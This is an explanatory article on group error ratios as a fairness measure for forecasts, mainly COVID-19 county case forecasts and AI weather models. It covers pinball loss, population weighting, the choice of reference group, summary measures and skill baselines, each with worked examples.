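# Group error ratios as a measure of fairness in forecasts

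## What does it mean to say a forecast is fair to groups?

A group error ratio is a forecast's average error for one group of people divided by its average error for another, the reference group. A ratio close to one means the forecast is off by about as much for both groups. Researchers have applied such ratios and similar measures mostly to forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties and to weather forecasts from AI models. The rationale is that a public forecast helps people prepare, so a group with a worse forecast gets less help. Whether that makes the forecast unfair depends on what "fair" means, and researchers who study algorithms have proposed several conflicting definitions.

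### Forecasts and their errors

A point forecast gives a single number, such as 100 new cases in a county next week. A quantile forecast gives several numbers, each with a level. The outcome should fall below the 0.5 quantile, or median, half the time, and below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten. A hospital can use a set of quantiles to see both the likely number of cases and how high the number could be in a bad week.

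The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public repository founded in 2020 that collects forecasts from more than 50 research groups, holds both kinds. For weekly cases in each county, it stores seven quantiles, from 0.025 to 0.975, so the range between the outermost two should contain the outcome 95% of the time. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) scored 36 teams' quantile forecasts, covering July 2020 to October 2022, to see whether they served some groups worse than others.

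Forecast error is a number saying how far a forecast was from the recorded outcome, meaning the value in the data. With a point forecast the obvious choice is the plain difference: a forecast of 100 and a record of 150 give an error of 50 cases. That will not do for a 0.9 quantile, which ought to lie above the outcome most of the time. The usual error for quantiles is the pinball loss. For a forecast quantile q at level t and an outcome y, the loss is

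- t(y − q) if y is at or above q,
- (1 − t)(q − y) if y is below q.

Suppose a county's forecast has three quantiles: 60 cases at level 0.1, 100 at level 0.5 and 180 at level 0.9. The table shows the loss for two possible outcomes.

| Level | Forecast | Loss if the county records 150 | Loss if it records 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 | 0.1 × 140 = 14 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
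| 0.9 | 180 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Average | | 12.3 | 27.3 |

In the row for level 0.9, an outcome 30 cases below the quantile gives a loss of 3, while an outcome only 20 cases above it gives a loss of 18, because each case above counts nine times as much as each case below. This asymmetry makes the loss suitable for quantiles. If a forecaster raises q by one case, the loss rises by 1 − t when the outcome is below q and falls by t when it is above. On average, these effects cancel exactly when the outcome has probability t of falling below q, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they believe in.

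Two of the COVID-19 papers print this formula with a sign error. In the version from Abrar and colleagues, the loss is negative whenever the outcome exceeds the quantile, which would reward forecasts for being too low. *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods on the Fairness of COVID-19* (Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues, 2024) has the same error in the other half of the formula. Both look like typing errors, since *DemOpts* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2024), a third paper from the same University of Maryland group, has the correct signs.

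### Three candidate meanings of "fair"

The simplest requirement is that forecasts miss by as much in one group as in another, for example in mostly White counties as in mostly Hispanic ones. The strict form, called error parity, requires the errors to have the same distribution in every group, while weaker versions require only the same average.

Demographic parity requires forecasts to have the same distribution in every group, regardless of the outcomes. This makes more sense for loans or job offers than for epidemics, where forecasts should differ if the disease is spreading faster in some counties than in others.

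Calibration within groups requires a forecast's probabilities to match how often events happen in each group. If the forecaster gives a 90% chance that cases will stay under some number, they should stay under it 90% of the time in the Hispanic counties and 90% of the time in the White ones.

Group error ratios belong with the demand for equal errors, in its weaker form, since they compare averages.

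### From yes-or-no predictions to numbers

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "will reoffend" and "will not". In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) include "overall accuracy equality" among their definitions of fairness, which requires the share of correct predictions to be the same in each group. They say people seldom use it because it combines two kinds of mistake that may matter very differently.

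Equal accuracy can hide a large difference between groups, as their own invented parole figures show. The algorithm classifies 600 of 1,000 women and 900 of 1,500 men correctly, so its accuracy is 60% for both and the definition is satisfied. But when it predicts success on parole, it is wrong 40% of the time for women and 57% of the time for men. The whole gap comes from the men's higher rate of failure, since the algorithm is equally good at recognising success in both sexes, and likewise failure. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) still uses the definition, also for a classifier, under the name "accuracy parity".

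Numerical forecasts need a different definition, because a forecast of 100 cases is almost never exactly right, so the share of correct predictions would be close to zero for every group. *Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) traces one early attempt to Calders and colleagues, who proposed in 2013 that the average residual, the forecast minus the outcome, should be equal across groups. This measure can show that forecasts run consistently high for one group and low for another, but not how large the errors are, since a forecast that is 50 cases too high one week and 50 too low the next has an average residual of zero.

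Squaring errors before averaging them stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, used squared errors to extend accuracy parity to numerical prediction. A model satisfies their definition when its mean squared error is the same in both groups. They had in mind cases such as a system that predicts healthcare spending, where much larger errors for one group of patients would be undesirable. Exact equality is rare, so they also defined an "error gap", the absolute difference between the two groups' errors. A group error ratio instead divides one group's error by the other's.

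Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose a stricter standard, error parity, which requires the whole distribution of errors to be the same in every group. They check this with a statistical test, using county COVID-19 projections as their worked case. The stricter standard matters because a ratio of average errors can miss important differences between groups. Suppose the forecast for one group of counties is off by 10 cases every week, while the forecast for another is off by 1 case in nine weeks out of ten and by 91 in the tenth. The average error is 10 in both groups, so the ratio is exactly one, but a health department would plan quite differently for each.

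The Maryland researchers then loosened the definition again for practical reasons. *DemOpts* presents a way to train forecasting models to have more equal errors. In it, Awasthi and colleagues adopt error parity, but they also count a smaller difference between groups as an improvement, even if a statistical test can still detect it. Smolyak and colleagues simplified the measure further by summarising each comparison as one ratio of average errors.

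### What the measure is called

Smolyak and colleagues call their ratio the Accuracy Equality Ratio, or AER, and credit it to Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*. The credit is only partly right. Castelnovo and colleagues define the relevant criterion as an equality, in which the probability of a correct prediction is the same in every group. They are writing about yes-or-no decisions, and they say that numerical predictions need different criteria. The only ratio among their definitions of group fairness is for demographic parity. It divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by another's, and a value near one counts as fair. Smolyak and colleagues seem to have applied the form of that ratio to equal accuracy themselves.

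The name is also a little misleading. The ratio is calculated from errors, so a high value means low accuracy for the group in the numerator. *Forecast hub fairness dashboard showing the average error ratio (AER) distribution* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) expands the same abbreviation as "average error ratio", which describes the calculation better.

Some papers write "Accuracy Equity Ratio" instead, which is easy to confuse with the older term "accuracy equity". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts used to judge the risk of reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score had "accuracy equity". Berk and colleagues found that this claim rested on a statistic called the AUC, the area under the curve that plots a score's true positive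 rate against its false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not (counting ties as half). Northpointe claimed that the AUC was the same for Black and White defendants.

Northpointe's "accuracy equity" means equal AUC across groups, and AUC measures only how well scores rank people. Adding twenty points to every Black defendant's score would leave the AUC within each group unchanged, because the order within each group would stay the same. Similarly, doubling every forecast for one set of counties would preserve the ranking of those counties, but the forecast errors could become enormous. Castelnovo and colleagues describe equal AUC as the analogue, for scores, of equal accuracy, and Berk and colleagues allow that the two ideas are related in spirit. But a finding of accuracy equity in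 Northpointe's sense does not show whether a group error ratio is near one.

### From forecast error to harm

The usual argument for wanting equal errors across groups is that officials act on forecasts, worse forecasts lead them to act at the wrong time, this harms the people affected, and it is unfair for that harm to fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Only the last claim is moral. The others are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven.

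There is fairly good evidence that officials consult forecasts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, drew on the Forecast Hub for its official communications. Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting*, report that both the CDC and the American Hospital Association urged hospitals and health officials to let forecasts guide their decisions. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, report that state and county forecasts informed policies on distancing and masks. This evidence does not establish how often a county's order was based on the forecast for that county rather than on last week's hospital admissions or the governor's politics.

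The weakest step in the argument is the one from a worse forecast to a mistimed decision. Suppose a county plans to issue a stay-at-home order once the forecast passes 500 cases a week. If the forecast runs too low as cases climb, the order comes late. If it runs too high as cases fall, the order stays in force longer than it needs to. An error of the same size at 50 cases a week changes nothing, because the forecast is still far below the threshold. The harm therefore depends on the direction and timing of the error, which are lost when errors are averaged. Smolyak and colleagues, who also use lockdown timing as their example, say only that inaccurate projections "could lead to sub-optimal timing".

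Huang and colleagues (2021) found that places that delayed their lockdowns had more cases in total, and Asahi and colleagues (2021) studied the economic damage from keeping lockdowns in place too long. If these findings hold generally, bad timing does harm in both directions, through illness when lockdowns start too late and lost income when they last too long.

The argument establishes harm to a *group* only if the officials who serve that group rely on forecasts about as much as officials elsewhere do, an assumption its defenders tend to leave unstated. A county that ignores its forecast loses nothing when the forecast is bad. Because a lockdown applies to everyone in a county, the argument also works more directly for groups of places than for racial or ethnic groups, whose members live in the same counties as everyone else.

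The moral premise can also vary. One could hold that any public service should work equally well for all groups, in which case a ratio of 0.5 is as bad as a ratio of 2. Smolyak and colleagues lean instead towards sparing minorities whom the pandemic had already hit hard from a further burden, and they worry more about ratios above one, where the minority counties have the larger errors. That is reasonable, but equality of errors only roughly captures this concern for people who are already badly off.

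Finally, the error that matters to the argument is not the same as the error researchers can measure. Whether a lockdown is late depends on the actual epidemic, but an audit scores forecasts against recorded cases. Tsai and colleagues describe what can happen when recorded cases diverge from actual ones. A community with little access to testing appears to have few cases, so models forecast few cases, resources go elsewhere, and testing in the community becomes even scarcer. Every forecast in that sequence could match the recorded cases, giving the community an error of zero even though help would arrive late.

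## How is a group error ratio calculated?

To calculate a group error ratio, a researcher scores the forecast for each place, adjusts the scores for population, averages them within each group, and divides each group's average by the reference group's. The ratio can change a good deal depending on how much weight each place gets and which group serves as the reference.

### From county scores to a ratio

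Awasthi and colleagues followed these steps with forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties. For each county, they averaged the pinball loss over seven quantiles, which gave an error in cases. They divided this error by the county's population and multiplied by 1,000, because counties with more people have more cases and so larger errors. They labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group, took the plain average of the errors within each group, and divided it by the average for the White counties.

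Let e be a county's error per 1,000 residents. For a group G and a reference group R, the formula is

- average error of G = (sum of e over the counties in G) ÷ (number of counties in G),
- group error ratio = (average error of G) ÷ (average error of R).

The ratio can take any value from zero upwards. It equals one when the group and the reference group have the same average error. It is above one when the group's average error is larger, and below one when it is smaller. A ratio of 1.5 means the group's average error is 50% larger than the reference group's.

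Suppose every county in the reference group has an error of 3 cases per 1,000 residents. The other group has two counties, one with 10,000 residents and an error of 6, and one with 90,000 residents and an error of 3. The average for this group is (6 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.5, so the ratio is 4.5 ÷ 3 = 1.5.

Skipping the adjustment for population could reverse the result. Measured in raw case counts, the small county's error is 60 and the large county's is 270, for an average of 165. If each reference county has 100,000 residents, its error is 300 cases, and the ratio is 0.55. The reference group then seems to have much worse forecasts, but only because its counties have more people. As Smolyak and colleagues point out, an error of 100 cases matters far more in a county of ten thousand people than in one of ten million.

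### Counting counties or counting people

The ratio of 1.5 gives the small county half the weight, although it holds only a tenth of the group's residents. Weighting each county by its population gives a different average:

(10,000 × 6 + 90,000 × 3) ÷ 100,000 = 3.3.

The ratio is then 3.3 ÷ 3 = 1.1. Adding up the group's errors in cases (60 + 270 = 330) and dividing by its total population gives the same 3.3.

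Both ratios are correct. The unweighted ratio of 1.5 compares the groups by the error in a typical county, while the weighted ratio of 1.1 compares them by the error in the county where a typical resident lives.

Smolyak and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues all use the unweighted ratio. This makes sense for testing whether forecasts serve county health departments equally well, since each department makes its own decisions. It fits less well with their concern for the people harmed by a mistimed decision. In the example, nine in ten residents of the supposedly worse-served group have a forecast as good as anyone's in the reference group. An unweighted average also gives Los Angeles County, with about ten million residents, the same weight as a rural county with a few thousand. The weighted ratio seems more natural for claims about how well forecasts serve Black or Hispanic people.

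A third possibility, used for weather forecasts, is to weight errors by area. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, compared the errors of AI weather models across countries, regions and income levels. The models forecast the weather at points on a grid whose cells get smaller towards the poles, so a plain average would count polar weather too heavily. Masi and Balestriero therefore weighted each cell by its area. This gives every square kilometre of a country equal weight, so Egypt's average mostly reflects errors over desert where hardly anyone lives. The researchers plan to add population density to their software.

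### Units, small errors and changes over time

The ratio has no unit because the numerator and denominator have the same unit, which cancels. It is therefore the same whether errors are counted per 1,000 or per 100,000 residents. Ratios can also be compared between forecasts of quantities measured in different units, which differences in error cannot. For example, Masi and Balestriero looked at temperature, in kelvins, and geopotential, a quantity related to air pressure, in square metres per second squared.

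Because the ratio divides by the reference group's error, it is undefined when that error is zero and unstable when it is small. Suppose one group has an error of 0.3 and the reference group's error falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3, although the first group's error has not changed and both groups still have excellent forecasts. With case forecasts, this could happen in periods when most counties report almost no cases.

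A ratio can penalise an algorithm that makes almost no errors for one group and few for another, even when a rival makes more errors for both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted to avoid this in its tests of face recognition software, according to *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* on the trade news site Biometric Update. For example, an algorithm with error rates of 0.01% and 0.1% has a ratio of 10. A rival with rates of 3% and 3.3% has a ratio of 1.1, but both groups would be better off with the first algorithm.

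A change in the ratio also doesn't show which group's forecasts changed. In the county example, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1 if the two counties' average error dropped from 4.5 to 3, or if the reference group's error rose from 3 to 4.5.

Smolyak and colleagues compared models trained on official case counts with models trained on corrected counts. One of their correction methods estimated cases from deaths. When the ratio for majority-Black counties went up under this method, the cause could have been larger errors in those counties or smaller errors in White counties, so they checked the average error for each group. Errors had gone up for nearly every group because the corrected counts were generally higher than the official ones. The ratios changed because errors rose by a larger proportion in some groups than in others. The researchers could not make the same check for their other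 correction method, which produced a trend on a different scale instead of a number of cases.

### How far is a ratio from one?

Researchers who want to rank models by fairness need to convert the ratio into a distance from parity. Awasthi and colleagues use |1 − ratio|, which gives different distances for the same disparity depending on which group has the larger error. If the group in the numerator has twice the error of the other, the ratio is 2 and the distance is 1. If the groups are swapped, the ratio is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. The distance can never exceed 1 for ratios below 1, but it has no limit for ratios above 1.

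The absolute logarithm, |log(ratio)|, avoids this. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for ratios of both 2 and 0.5, and zero at parity. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor, 2022), a World Health Organization review, calls for plotting ratios on a logarithmic scale for the same reason.

Other methods also treat the groups alike. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) divide the smaller value by the larger and subtract the result from one, which gives 0.5 in both cases. *Aequitas*, a software toolkit for auditing algorithms (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), accepts any ratio between a limit t and 1/t, so a lower limit of 0.8 goes with an upper limit of 1.25.

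Measuring a ratio's distance from parity as its plain difference from 1 or as the absolute value of its natural logarithm can change which model looks fairer. For example, if one model has a ratio of 1.6 and another has a ratio of 0.5, the second is closer to parity by plain difference (0.5 against 0.6), but the first is closer by absolute logarithm (0.47 against 0.69).

Averaging ratios can make whichever group is in the numerator appear to have the worse forecasts. If the ratio is 2 in one week and 0.5 in the next, the mean is 1.25, and it is still 1.25 if the groups are swapped. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives zero, which means no disparity in either direction.

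The plain distance penalizes ratios above one more heavily, and those ratios worry Smolyak and colleagues most. One could defend the measure on that ground, but the extra weight is only a by-product of the arithmetic. Someone who cares more about errors in minority counties would do better to choose a weight and state it.

Any distance also does not show the direction of a disparity. For their model before any correction, Awasthi and colleagues report distances of 0.811 for Asian counties, 0.764 for Black counties and 0.093 for Hispanic ones. The Asian and Black counties had by far the smallest errors, with ratios of 0.19 and 0.24, but their large distances could easily be misread as meaning that the forecasts served them worst. If the errors of the Asian and White counties had been swapped, the ratio would have been 5.3 and the distance 4.3.

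### Ratios and differences

Group errors can also be compared by subtracting one from the other, but the difference and the ratio can give opposite results on whether a disparity is shrinking. Suppose the reference group's error rises from 1 to 3 and the other group's rises from 2 to 5. The ratio improves, falling from 2 to 1.67, while the gap widens from 1 to 2. Similarly, the model that Awasthi and colleagues trained to equalise errors brought the ratio for Black counties closer to one but widened their gap with White counties.

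People who measure health inequalities have long known that relative and absolute measures can disagree. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (2013) explains that when a disease becomes rarer in every group, the healthier group can have the larger percentage fall but the smaller absolute fall. Following earlier reviews, it recommends reporting both measures. The two often agree, though. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition* (2023), a study of 59 countries, tried six summary measures with absolute and relative versions of the time trends and found very similar results.

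Yeh and colleagues argue that researchers should generally prefer the ratio to the difference. If an algorithm wrongly flags 1% of one group and 2% of another as likely criminals, the difference is only one percentage point, but members of the second group are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. When Yeh and colleagues asked five teams why their papers had used differences, all five said that earlier papers had done so.

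Their mathematical argument starts from an identity:

gap = (1 − smaller error ÷ larger error) × larger error.

They consider rates, which cannot exceed 1, so the gap is never larger than the term in brackets. A ratio close to 1 therefore ensures a small gap. The reverse isn't true, because rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point even though one is twice the other.

This guarantee is of little use for case forecasts, because their errors have no such ceiling. Errors of 45 and 50 cases have the same ratio as errors of 450 and 500, but the first pair differs by 5 cases and the second by 50. Yeh and colleagues also found that the two measures nearly coincide when the values stay in a narrow range well away from zero. Forecast errors in an epidemic tend not to stay in such a range, because they rise and fall with the number of cases, so auditors should expect the measures to disagree.

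Whether the gap or the ratio matters more depends on the harm that errors cause. If each additional case of error harms a hospital about equally, the gap shows how much more harm one group bears. The ratio shows the proportional difference in how well the forecasts serve the groups, even when the stakes are low. There is little reason to publish only one, because both can be calculated from the two group averages.

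### Choosing the reference group

Saleiro and colleagues list three possible reference groups: the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the measure (here, the smallest error), and a historically favoured group. In the COVID-19 studies, White counties are both the largest and the historically favoured group. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor add two other reference points, the population average and a fixed target. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit associated with Microsoft, lets users compare groups with each other or with the overall figure.

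The table shows what three of these choices do to the uncorrected model's errors from Awasthi and colleagues.

| Counties | Number | Error per 1,000 people | Ratio to White counties | Ratio to Asian counties (smallest error) | Ratio to all counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.482 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Black | 127 | 0.600 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic | 126 | 2.784 | 1.09 | 5.78 | 1.13 |
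| White | 2,825 | 2.546 | 1 | 5.28 | 1.03 |

All three columns of ratios use the same forecasts, and the comparisons between groups are the same in each. For example, the Hispanic counties' error is always about 4.6 times the Black counties'. But the choice of reference group changes which groups look well served. The Hispanic counties are close to parity when White counties are the reference, but appear almost six times worse off than they could be when Asian counties are the reference.

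The Asian group may only appear to be the best served, because it has just six counties and its small error may be partly due to luck or local conditions. The best-served group can also change from one model to the next, and then the two models' ratios have different references. An advantage of using the best-served group as the reference is that every ratio is at least one, which makes all the shortfalls easy to see.

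Comparing each group with the whole population has a different drawback, which is that it understates the disparity because each group is part of the overall average. White counties make up 92% of the total, so the overall average is close to their own, and their ratio would stay close to one however good or bad their forecasts were. The problem remains even when two groups are the same size. If their errors are 3 and 4.5, the overall average is 3.75 and the ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, whereas dividing the larger error by the smaller gives 1.5.

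A fixed target, such as an error of 2 cases per 1,000, can be used to judge whether the forecast is good enough for each group. The forecasts for the White and Hispanic counties both miss this target. Of the reference points listed, only a fixed target allows the forecast to be rated poor for every group at once.

### Summarising many groups

One ratio is enough to compare two groups. Four groups form six pairs, and the 231 countries and territories that Masi and Balestriero studied form more than 26,000, so researchers look for a single number to summarize the comparisons. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the summary measures in common use and called them "meta-metrics". The next table applies several of them to the four county groups.

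| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 2.784 − 0.482 | 2.30 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 2.784 ÷ 0.482 | 5.8 |
| Worst group ÷ arithmetic mean | 2.784 ÷ 1.603 | 1.7 |
| Worst group ÷ geometric mean | 2.784 ÷ 1.197 | 2.3 |
| Variance, groups weighted equally | mean squared distance from 1.603 | 1.14 |
| Variance, groups weighted by number of counties | mean squared distance from 2.472 | 0.16 |

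The largest gap and the worst-to-best ratio are easy to explain, but they depend on only two groups. If the Black counties' error rose from 0.6 to 2.5, neither number would change. The variance uses every group, but it is hard to interpret because its unit is the square of the original. It also depends heavily on weighting, falling from 1.14 to 0.16 when each group is weighted by its number of counties, because most counties are White and close to the overall average. The US National Center for Health Statistics report *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (2005) treats weighting as a choice the analyst has to make. Equal weights suit the view that each group, however small, has its own claim to good forecasts.

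For each face recognition algorithm, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several of these summaries, including the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean. It also gives the average absolute logarithm of each group's ratio to the geometric mean, which uses all the groups and treats errors above and below the mean alike. By this last measure, a typical group's error differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 2.2 for the four county groups. According to Biometric Update, NIST's leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean. This ratio depends less on the best group than the worst-to-best ratio does, but it can't be calculated if any group has an error of zero, because the geometric mean is then zero.

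Masi and Balestriero chose the largest gap and the variance. For every model they tested, both shrank when they used fewer groups, partly because merging countries into regions averages away the extremes. A model with a smaller gap between income levels than between countries is therefore not necessarily fairer with respect to income. Gaps can be safely compared only between models scored on the same groups. Masi and Balestriero also checked whether a few unusual places explained the large gaps, but removing outliers reduced them only slightly. Small groups can also inflate these summaries by chance, and Lum and colleagues showed that the usual summaries overstate the true differences for this reason.

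## Which measure of error should the ratio use?

A group can seem to have a much worse forecast than the reference group under one measure of error and a much better one under another. Suppose a group of counties records 100 cases per 100,000 residents in a week when its forecast was 120, while the reference group records 20 and its forecast was 28. The forecasts are off by 20 and 8 cases per 100,000, so the ratio of absolute errors is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. As a share of recorded cases, the errors are 20% and 40%, so the ratio of percentage errors is 0.5.

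The table shows the results of several common measures for the same week. The second row assumes that the group has 50,000 residents and the reference group has 500,000. The other rows use cases per 100,000.

| Error measure | Group | Reference group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error per 100,000 residents | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Absolute error in cases | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Signed error (forecast minus outcome) | +20 | +8 | 2.5 |
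| Squared error | 400 | 64 | 6.25 |
| Percentage of the outcome | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Pinball loss, if the forecasts are 0.9 quantiles | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

### What each measure treats as serious

Absolute error per resident gives every unexpected case the same weight, which suits decisions whose consequences depend on the number of cases. If one case in ten needs a hospital bed, hospitals that trust the forecast will hold two unneeded beds per 100,000 residents in the first group and 0.8 in the reference group. But absolute errors are usually larger where a disease is more common, so the ratio partly reflects how much disease each group has. If every forecast is 20% too high, a group with five times as many cases per resident as the reference group will have a ratio of 5.

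Percentage error removes that effect. It suits a health department whose staff and budget already match its usual caseload, since a forecast that is 40% out disrupts its plans more than one that is 20% out, whatever the number of cases. But it works poorly when counts are small. If the forecast is three cases and the county records one, the error is 200%, and if the county records none, the error is undefined. Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest dividing by the average of the forecast and the outcome instead. This gives a finite answer, but when the outcome is zero the answer is always 200%, whether the forecast was one case or a thousand. Adding up a group's absolute errors and dividing by its total cases is usually safer, because counties with almost no cases then have little influence.

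Percentage errors are also lopsided. A forecast can be too low by at most 100%, since it can't go below zero cases, but it can be too high by any amount. Groups whose forecasts run low therefore tend to look better served than groups whose forecasts run high.

With squared error, a miss twice as big counts four times as much. This makes sense if hospitals can absorb small surprises but not a surge. Researchers often take the square root of the average squared error, called the root mean squared error (RMSE), which restores the original unit but keeps the emphasis on large misses. In the earlier example, both forecasts are off by 10 cases on average, but the RMSE is 10 for the steady one and about 29 for the one that misses by 91 cases every tenth week. However, one bad week or one mistyped record can determine the ratio.

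### Forecasts that always run high or low

Suppose two groups both record 100 cases per 100,000 every week. The forecast is always 80 for one group and 120 for the reference group. The absolute error is 20 for both, so the ratio is one. The ratio is also one with squared or percentage error.

The health department with the low forecasts would open too few testing sites, schedule too few nurses and warn the public too late. The one with the high forecasts would pay for staff it didn't need and might postpone operations to free up beds that stayed empty. Residents might also stop listening to its warnings. In an epidemic, a shortage of care is usually worse than a surplus. This is why Gursoy and Kakadiaris think absolute errors rarely suit real decisions. To keep the sign when squaring, they suggest multiplying each error by its absolute value, so that −20 becomes −400.

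The average signed error shows the difference, since it is −20 for one group and +20 for the other, but it does not work well in a ratio. Here the ratio would be −1, which has no useful meaning, and if the reference group's positive and negative errors nearly cancelled, the ratio would be very large. An auditor would do better to publish the two signed averages next to the ratio of absolute errors.

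Pinball loss can depend on the direction of the error, but only at some levels. If 80 and 120 are forecasts for the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 18 for the group with the low forecast and 2 for the reference group, a ratio of 9. At level 0.1 the losses swap and the ratio is one ninth. Averaging over levels that are symmetric around the median, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's seven levels are, largely cancels the effect of direction. If a forecast's quantiles are spread evenly on either side of its median, an outcome 20 cases above the median gives the same average loss as one 20 cases below. Auditors who worry about shortages should therefore report the upper quantiles separately.

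### Comparing the forecast with a simple baseline

None of these measures accounts for some places being harder to forecast than others. A forecast can be accurate just because the weather is easy to predict, so CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, distinguishes accuracy from skill. Accuracy is how closely a forecast matches the outcome. Skill is how much more accurate the forecast is than a simple baseline, such as "persistence", which assumes that nothing will change, or "climatology", which gives the long-run average for the place and season.

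To build skill into a group error ratio, a researcher divides each group's average error by the baseline's average error for the same group, and then takes the ratio:

- relative error of G = (forecast's average error in G) ÷ (baseline's average error in G),
- baseline-adjusted ratio = (relative error of G) ÷ (relative error of R).

The result equals the forecast's ordinary group error ratio divided by the baseline's.

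In the opening example, suppose the first group had 60 cases per 100,000 the week before and the reference group had 10. A baseline that repeats last week's number is off by 40 for the first group and 10 for the reference group. Dividing the forecast's errors, 20 and 8, by the baseline's gives relative errors of 0.5 and 0.8, and an adjusted ratio of 0.63. By this measure the forecast is better for the first group, although its absolute error there is two and a half times as large.

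Forecasters often report a skill score, which is one minus the relative error. The scores here are 0.5 and 0.2. Skill scores are poorly suited to ratios because a forecast only as accurate as the baseline has a score of zero, and a less accurate one has a negative score.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of error measure. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) tested six AI weather models and three conventional ones on land temperatures 10 to 15 days ahead. Persistence did worst. Only two of the AI models, FuXi and ArchesWeather, beat climatology on average, with RMSEs 8.0% and 5.3% lower. In six episodes of extreme heat, however, climatology's error nearly doubled, and persistence beat it. A model compared with climatology could therefore look unskilled in an ordinary month and very skilled in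 a heatwave. The fairest practice is to fix one baseline in advance and use it for every group.

A more serious objection is that adjusting for a baseline can hide a gap that comes from poor data. Suppose clinics in one group report late, so its recorded cases jump around from week to week. The baseline's error is 60 and the forecast's is 30. In the reference group, where clinics report on time, the errors are 20 and 10. The forecast's error is half the baseline's in both groups, so the adjusted ratio is one, but the first group's health department must plan with a forecast that is three times as far off. Better reporting might fix this, but someone who sees only the adjusted ratio could conclude that nothing needs fixing.

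Defenders of the adjustment can reply that it measures only whether the forecaster did equally well for both groups with the data available. In the example, the forecaster halved the baseline's error for each group, so a different model may not help much, and the money would be better spent on the clinics. This is a good reply as long as the researcher also publishes the raw ratio of 3, because reporting only the adjusted ratio hides the gap.

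A well-chosen baseline can also answer part of the objection. In weather forecasting, missing observations worsen the starting point for both the forecast and persistence, but they have much less effect on climatology, the long-run average. A place with few weather stations will therefore tend to show lower skill against climatology, which keeps the data problem visible. Even so, the baseline's error is only a rough guide to how hard a place is to forecast, and it is not the same as the unavoidable error.

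### Do poor countries have worse weather forecasts?

Two sets of researchers have given opposite answers to this question, probably largely because they measured error differently.

Masi and Balestriero scored six AI models on their 2020 forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up and geopotential about 5.5 kilometres up. The forecasts were made every 12 hours and looked up to ten days ahead. The study used raw RMSE, with no baseline, and measured error against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with short-range forecasts from a conventional model. It calculated the error for each of 231 territories and also grouped the territories into the World Bank's four income classes.

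At 12 hours ahead, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries, with one negligible exception. By 48 hours the pattern had reversed, and every model's error rose with national income for both temperature and geopotential. The gap kept growing after that. For Google DeepMind's GraphCast, the largest gap in temperature error between income classes was 0.06 kelvins at 12 hours, 0.09 at 48 hours, 0.7 at five days and 2.1 at ten days. Masi and Balestriero describe this as a growing bias against high-income countries.

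*Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (Linsenmeier and Shrader, 2023) found that temperature forecasts from conventional models are much better in rich countries. On average, a seven-day-ahead forecast in a high-income country is more accurate than a one-day-ahead forecast in a low-income country. Forecasts have improved since 1985, but the gap has persisted.

The conflict probably doesn't come only from comparing AI models with conventional ones. At seven days ahead, GraphCast's RMSE was about 1.4 kelvins higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Since errors grow with lead time, its one-day forecasts for poor countries must have been more accurate than its seven-day forecasts for rich countries, the reverse of what Linsenmeier and Shrader found. Conventional models would have to behave very differently from AI models to produce both results under the same measure.

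Linsenmeier and Shrader don't name their error measure or their observations in the abstract. Their result would be surprising if they measured raw errors in degrees against a reconstruction like ERA5, but much less so if they used a measure of skill, a correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal, or readings from weather stations.

### Steady temperatures in the tropics

Most low-income countries are in or near the tropics, where temperatures vary little from their seasonal average. Decancq and colleagues note that temperatures vary far more towards the poles. The small variation in the tropics can by itself give them a low RMSE.

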